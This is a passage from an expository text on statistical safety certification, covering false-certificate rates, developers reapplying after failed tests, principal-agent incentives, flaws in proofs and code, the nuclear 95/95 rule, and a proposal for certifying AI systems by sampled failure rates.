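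Let u be the fraction of candidate systems that are unsafe, and s the probability that a safe one passes. If every unsafe system passes with probability δ, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(unsafe | certified) = uδ / (uδ + (1 − u)s).

Suppose a regulator certifies systems at a stated confidence of 99%, and 1% of unsafe systems pass. If 20% of 1,000 candidates are unsafe and half of the safe ones pass, the regulator approves two unsafe systems and 400 safe ones, so a certified system has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. If 90% are unsafe and only 10% of the safe ones pass, the regulator approves nine unsafe systems and ten safe ones, and that chance is 47% at the same stated confidence.

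The 47% is a worst case, because an unsafe system passes with probability 0.01 only if it is just over the limit. A system with twice the limit, 4.6% bad tasks, passes with probability about 0.00009. If all 900 unsafe candidates were like this, only 0.8% of certified systems would be unsafe.

To turn a certificate into a degree of belief, the regulator has to make an assumption about the candidates' failure rates. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Pál and Makai (2002) consider the case where every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. After n items without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is below ε is then 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1). With 200 exactly known tasks and ε = 0.0228, this is 99.0%, almost the same as the stated confidence. Under this assumption, nearly 98% of candidates are unsafe, but most are so far over the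 limit that they would almost never pass the test. The assumption would be a poor one for developers who stop improving a system as soon as they think it might pass.

### Repeated attempts and the incentive to apply

A developer whose system fails certification can make a small change and apply again. Each attempt is valid by itself because it uses new tasks and new trials, unlike picking the best of several certificates from one data set. But if every version is just over the limit, the probability of at least one false certificate in twenty attempts at δ = 0.01 can be as high as 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

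The regulator can divide δ among the attempts. With twenty equal shares of 0.0005, a system without shortfalls gets ε = 0.0377 instead of 0.0230. This works only if developers must register every attempt, including failed ones.

Whether developers submit unsafe systems depends on what approval is worth to them. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and gives an ineffective drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one, and effective drugs had an 80% chance of approval, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

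Submitting a bad candidate isn't profitable on average if the chance of a false approval times the value of approval is less than the cost of an attempt. At δ = 0.01, approval must be worth less than 100 times that cost. Repeated attempts don't change this, because each one costs the same. However, if the tests run entirely in simulation, an attempt may cost almost nothing, and the regulator would need to charge a fee.

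Bates and colleagues also applied the rule to simplified versions of US drug approval, with trial costs of $50 million and a profit of $10 billion after approval. On average, a company testing a placebo would lose $44 million if two trials must both succeed, but gain $444 million if one success in two trials is enough.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to applicants who gather evidence gradually and stop when they like. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, and the probability that a bad candidate's score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. A reward r for reaching that level therefore costs the regulator at most r/a on average when the candidate is bad. The regulator can offer rewards at several levels as long as these average costs add up to no more than the applicant's entry fee, which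 serves as a budget of money much as δ serves as a budget of probability.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models applicants who pay for each sample and decide how many to collect. In this model, a very low error threshold keeps out bad products, but it also discourages companies with good products and small markets from applying.

### Assumptions that neither share covers

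Both shares of δ cover only chance errors in a procedure that works as described. A certificate can also be false for several other reasons, and lowering δ makes none of them less likely.

The tasks in use may differ from those in the test. If 10% of the tasks in use come from outside the sampled population, up to 12% of the total could be bad even though ε is 0.023. If the tester knows that no kind of task is more than three times as common in use as in testing, they can conclude that at most 6.9% are bad.

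The sampled tasks may be dependent. Suppose the tester draws 40 buildings at random and takes five tasks from each. If tasks in the same building tend to succeed or fail together, the 200 tasks give little more information than 40 independent tasks, for which ε is 0.11.

The performance measure may leave out something that matters. A delivery robot can have a high arrival rate and still frighten pedestrians. Even when testers measure everything relevant, they may combine the results wrongly. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, simulated 100 runs of a device with two outputs, each of which had to stay within a range. Each output left its range in two runs, and in four runs at least one output did. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on the proportion of safe runs is 93.8% for each output separately, but 91.1% for the device as a whole.

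The code or the proof may also be wrong, as in the unsound model checkers that Budde and colleagues found. Comparison with a known truth catches some of these errors. However, the reference runs of Schnitzer and colleagues could not reveal the gap in the proof of their Theorem 5.1, because it does serious harm only at much larger values of β than they used. A more demanding test is to run the whole program 10,000 times on an artificial population just over the limit, at the largest β the program allows. If δ is 0.01, more than about 130 false certificates would be strong evidence of a mistake.

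*StatWhy* (2024) presents a tool that checks whether programmers have correctly stated the requirements of the statistical tests in their code. The tool can catch a forgotten assumption or an uncorrected multiple comparison. But a programmer can correctly state that a test requires independent tasks and still run it on dependent ones.

### When a smaller δ adds little

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

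P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may well be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. A particle collider in the United States ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been left to observe the Earth's destruction.

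A task certificate can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculations, which correspond roughly to the proof, the assumptions about how the tester drew the tasks, and the code. Suppose there is a 1% chance that at least one of these is flawed, and that a flawed procedure passes an unsafe system 30% of the time. The table shows the effect of lowering δ under these assumptions, with 200 tasks, β = 0.01 and no shortfalls.

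| δ | Chance that an unsafe system passes | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0129 | 0.0230 |
| 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.0343 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0455 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0030 | 0.0674 |

Lowering δ to 0.001 is worthwhile, but below that, δ is small compared with the chance of a flaw. Reducing it further weakens the certified claim and barely lowers the chance that the claim is false.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily make a risk estimate too high. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the estimate is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. The objection is stronger for certificates, since many mistakes only make them too cautious. The 30% in the example allows for such mistakes, but both it and the 1% are guesses.

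The reply in favour of stating δ explicitly is that it makes testers rigorous about the part of the problem they can calculate. They have to account for every source of chance error, and others can check the arithmetic. Without a stated δ, there would be no way to decide whether 200 tasks are enough.

It also helps the tester decide where to spend money. Suppose δ is 0.001 and the chance that an unsafe system passes is 0.0040. Lowering δ to 0.0001 without raising ε takes a third more tasks and reduces that chance to 0.0031. With δ still at 0.001, a second team that repeats the work with its own code and finds half of all flaws would reduce it to 0.0025. Ord and colleagues likewise consider independent replication the most effective way to remove such errors.

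### The 95/95 rule for nuclear reactors

δ and ε often come from convention. In 1988 the United States began to allow realistic computer models in analyses of reactor accidents where coolant is lost. Operators had to show a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within its safety limits. In its 1989 guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted 95% as high enough, "primarily for consistency with standard engineering practice".

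That figure corresponds to ε = 0.05. Grabaskas, Bucknor and colleagues (2015) explain in *Quantifying Safety Margin Using the Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC)* that the second 95 came later, when engineers adopted 95% confidence, or δ = 0.05, as the accepted way to meet the requirement. They stress that the first number allows for uncertainty about the reactor, while the second measures only how accurately the sample of runs represents that uncertainty.

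An operator meets the 95/95 rule if none of 59 runs of the computer model, each with randomly drawn inputs, exceeds the limit. As in the tolerance-limit example from quality control, 59 runs are enough because 0.95^59 is about 0.048, which is below 0.05. The model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so each run is an item with known performance and needs no share of δ.

Pál and Makai, whose earlier work helped to establish the rule, later criticised it. A second set of 59 runs has a 50% chance of producing a higher maximum than the first, so a regulator's own analysis may well show a smaller safety margin than the operator's. Analysts also rarely mention that the same 59 runs support other claims, such as that the highest output bounds 98% of outcomes with 70% confidence. Pál and Makai also considered a hypothetical device that violates its limit in 1% of its possible states.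 Of 100 simulated analyses with 59 runs each, 55 showed no violation.

The problem in the last result lies more in the chosen ε than in the statistics. A device with violations in 1% of states satisfies a rule that permits 5%, so the passes in 55 analyses were correct. They would be wrong only if someone took a pass to mean that violations never occur. If 1% is too many, the regulator needs a smaller ε, which at 99/99 requires at least 459 runs.

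The complaint about repeatability is fair, because the other 45 analyses would have failed a device that meets the rule. More runs would help, since using 181 runs and allowing up to four violations would keep the confidence at 95% and pass this device about 96% of the time. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a conference paper by nuclear engineers, defends the method behind the rule as a robust way to provide assurance, even though the results come from simulation.

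### A proposal for AI regulation

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify AI systems statistically. They argue that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe but do not specify how much risk is acceptable. A public authority would first set a maximum failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then test the system and receive a certificate if an upper bound on its failure rate is below the maximum.

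Levy and Perl write δ for the acceptable failure rate, which plays the role of ε in the task certificate, and α for the chance of a false certificate. They insist that engineers must not set the failure rate and developers must not choose their own, because it is a judgement about what society will tolerate. They call for public deliberation, after which standards bodies would turn the agreed figures into technical standards. Developers would help define the range of inputs, since they know how people will use the system.

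The test takes a random sample of inputs (the items) and disturbs each one many times (the trials). It fits a normal curve to the system's confidence scores to estimate how often a disturbance causes an error for each input, then averages these estimates and adds a Hoeffding margin. The margin covers chance variation in the average, but not the bias that a poor fit introduces into every estimate.

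Levy and Perl acknowledge this and other limits. When the disturbances are typing errors in text, the scores often fail the test for normality, and the method then can't provide a valid certificate. Random sampling may miss a small region of inputs where the system fails badly. The certificate applies only within the chosen range of inputs, and a badly chosen range may leave out the real hazards. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that developers may have to abandon systems that are safe enough. Industry has not yet adopted the tools, and the paper's main example, an automatic braking system, is a proof of concept rather than a deployed product.

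In that example, Levy and Perl borrow the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even if one reads the limit as a rate per input and the system never fails, a Hoeffding margin that small at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion sampled inputs, while the exact binomial bound requires 4.6 billion. When the normality test failed on text, the method's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. An error of that size is small enough for a limit of 5%, but it is more than a million times the aviation limit.

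The proposal also leaves open who chooses α. The authority fixes the failure rate and the range of inputs, but the paper uses 99% confidence only as an example. The proposal encourages developers to retrain and retest a system that fails, and requires a new certificate after every major update. Unless the authority also fixes α and decides how to count repeated attempts, a developer whose system has a failure rate just over the limit could keep applying until the system passes.
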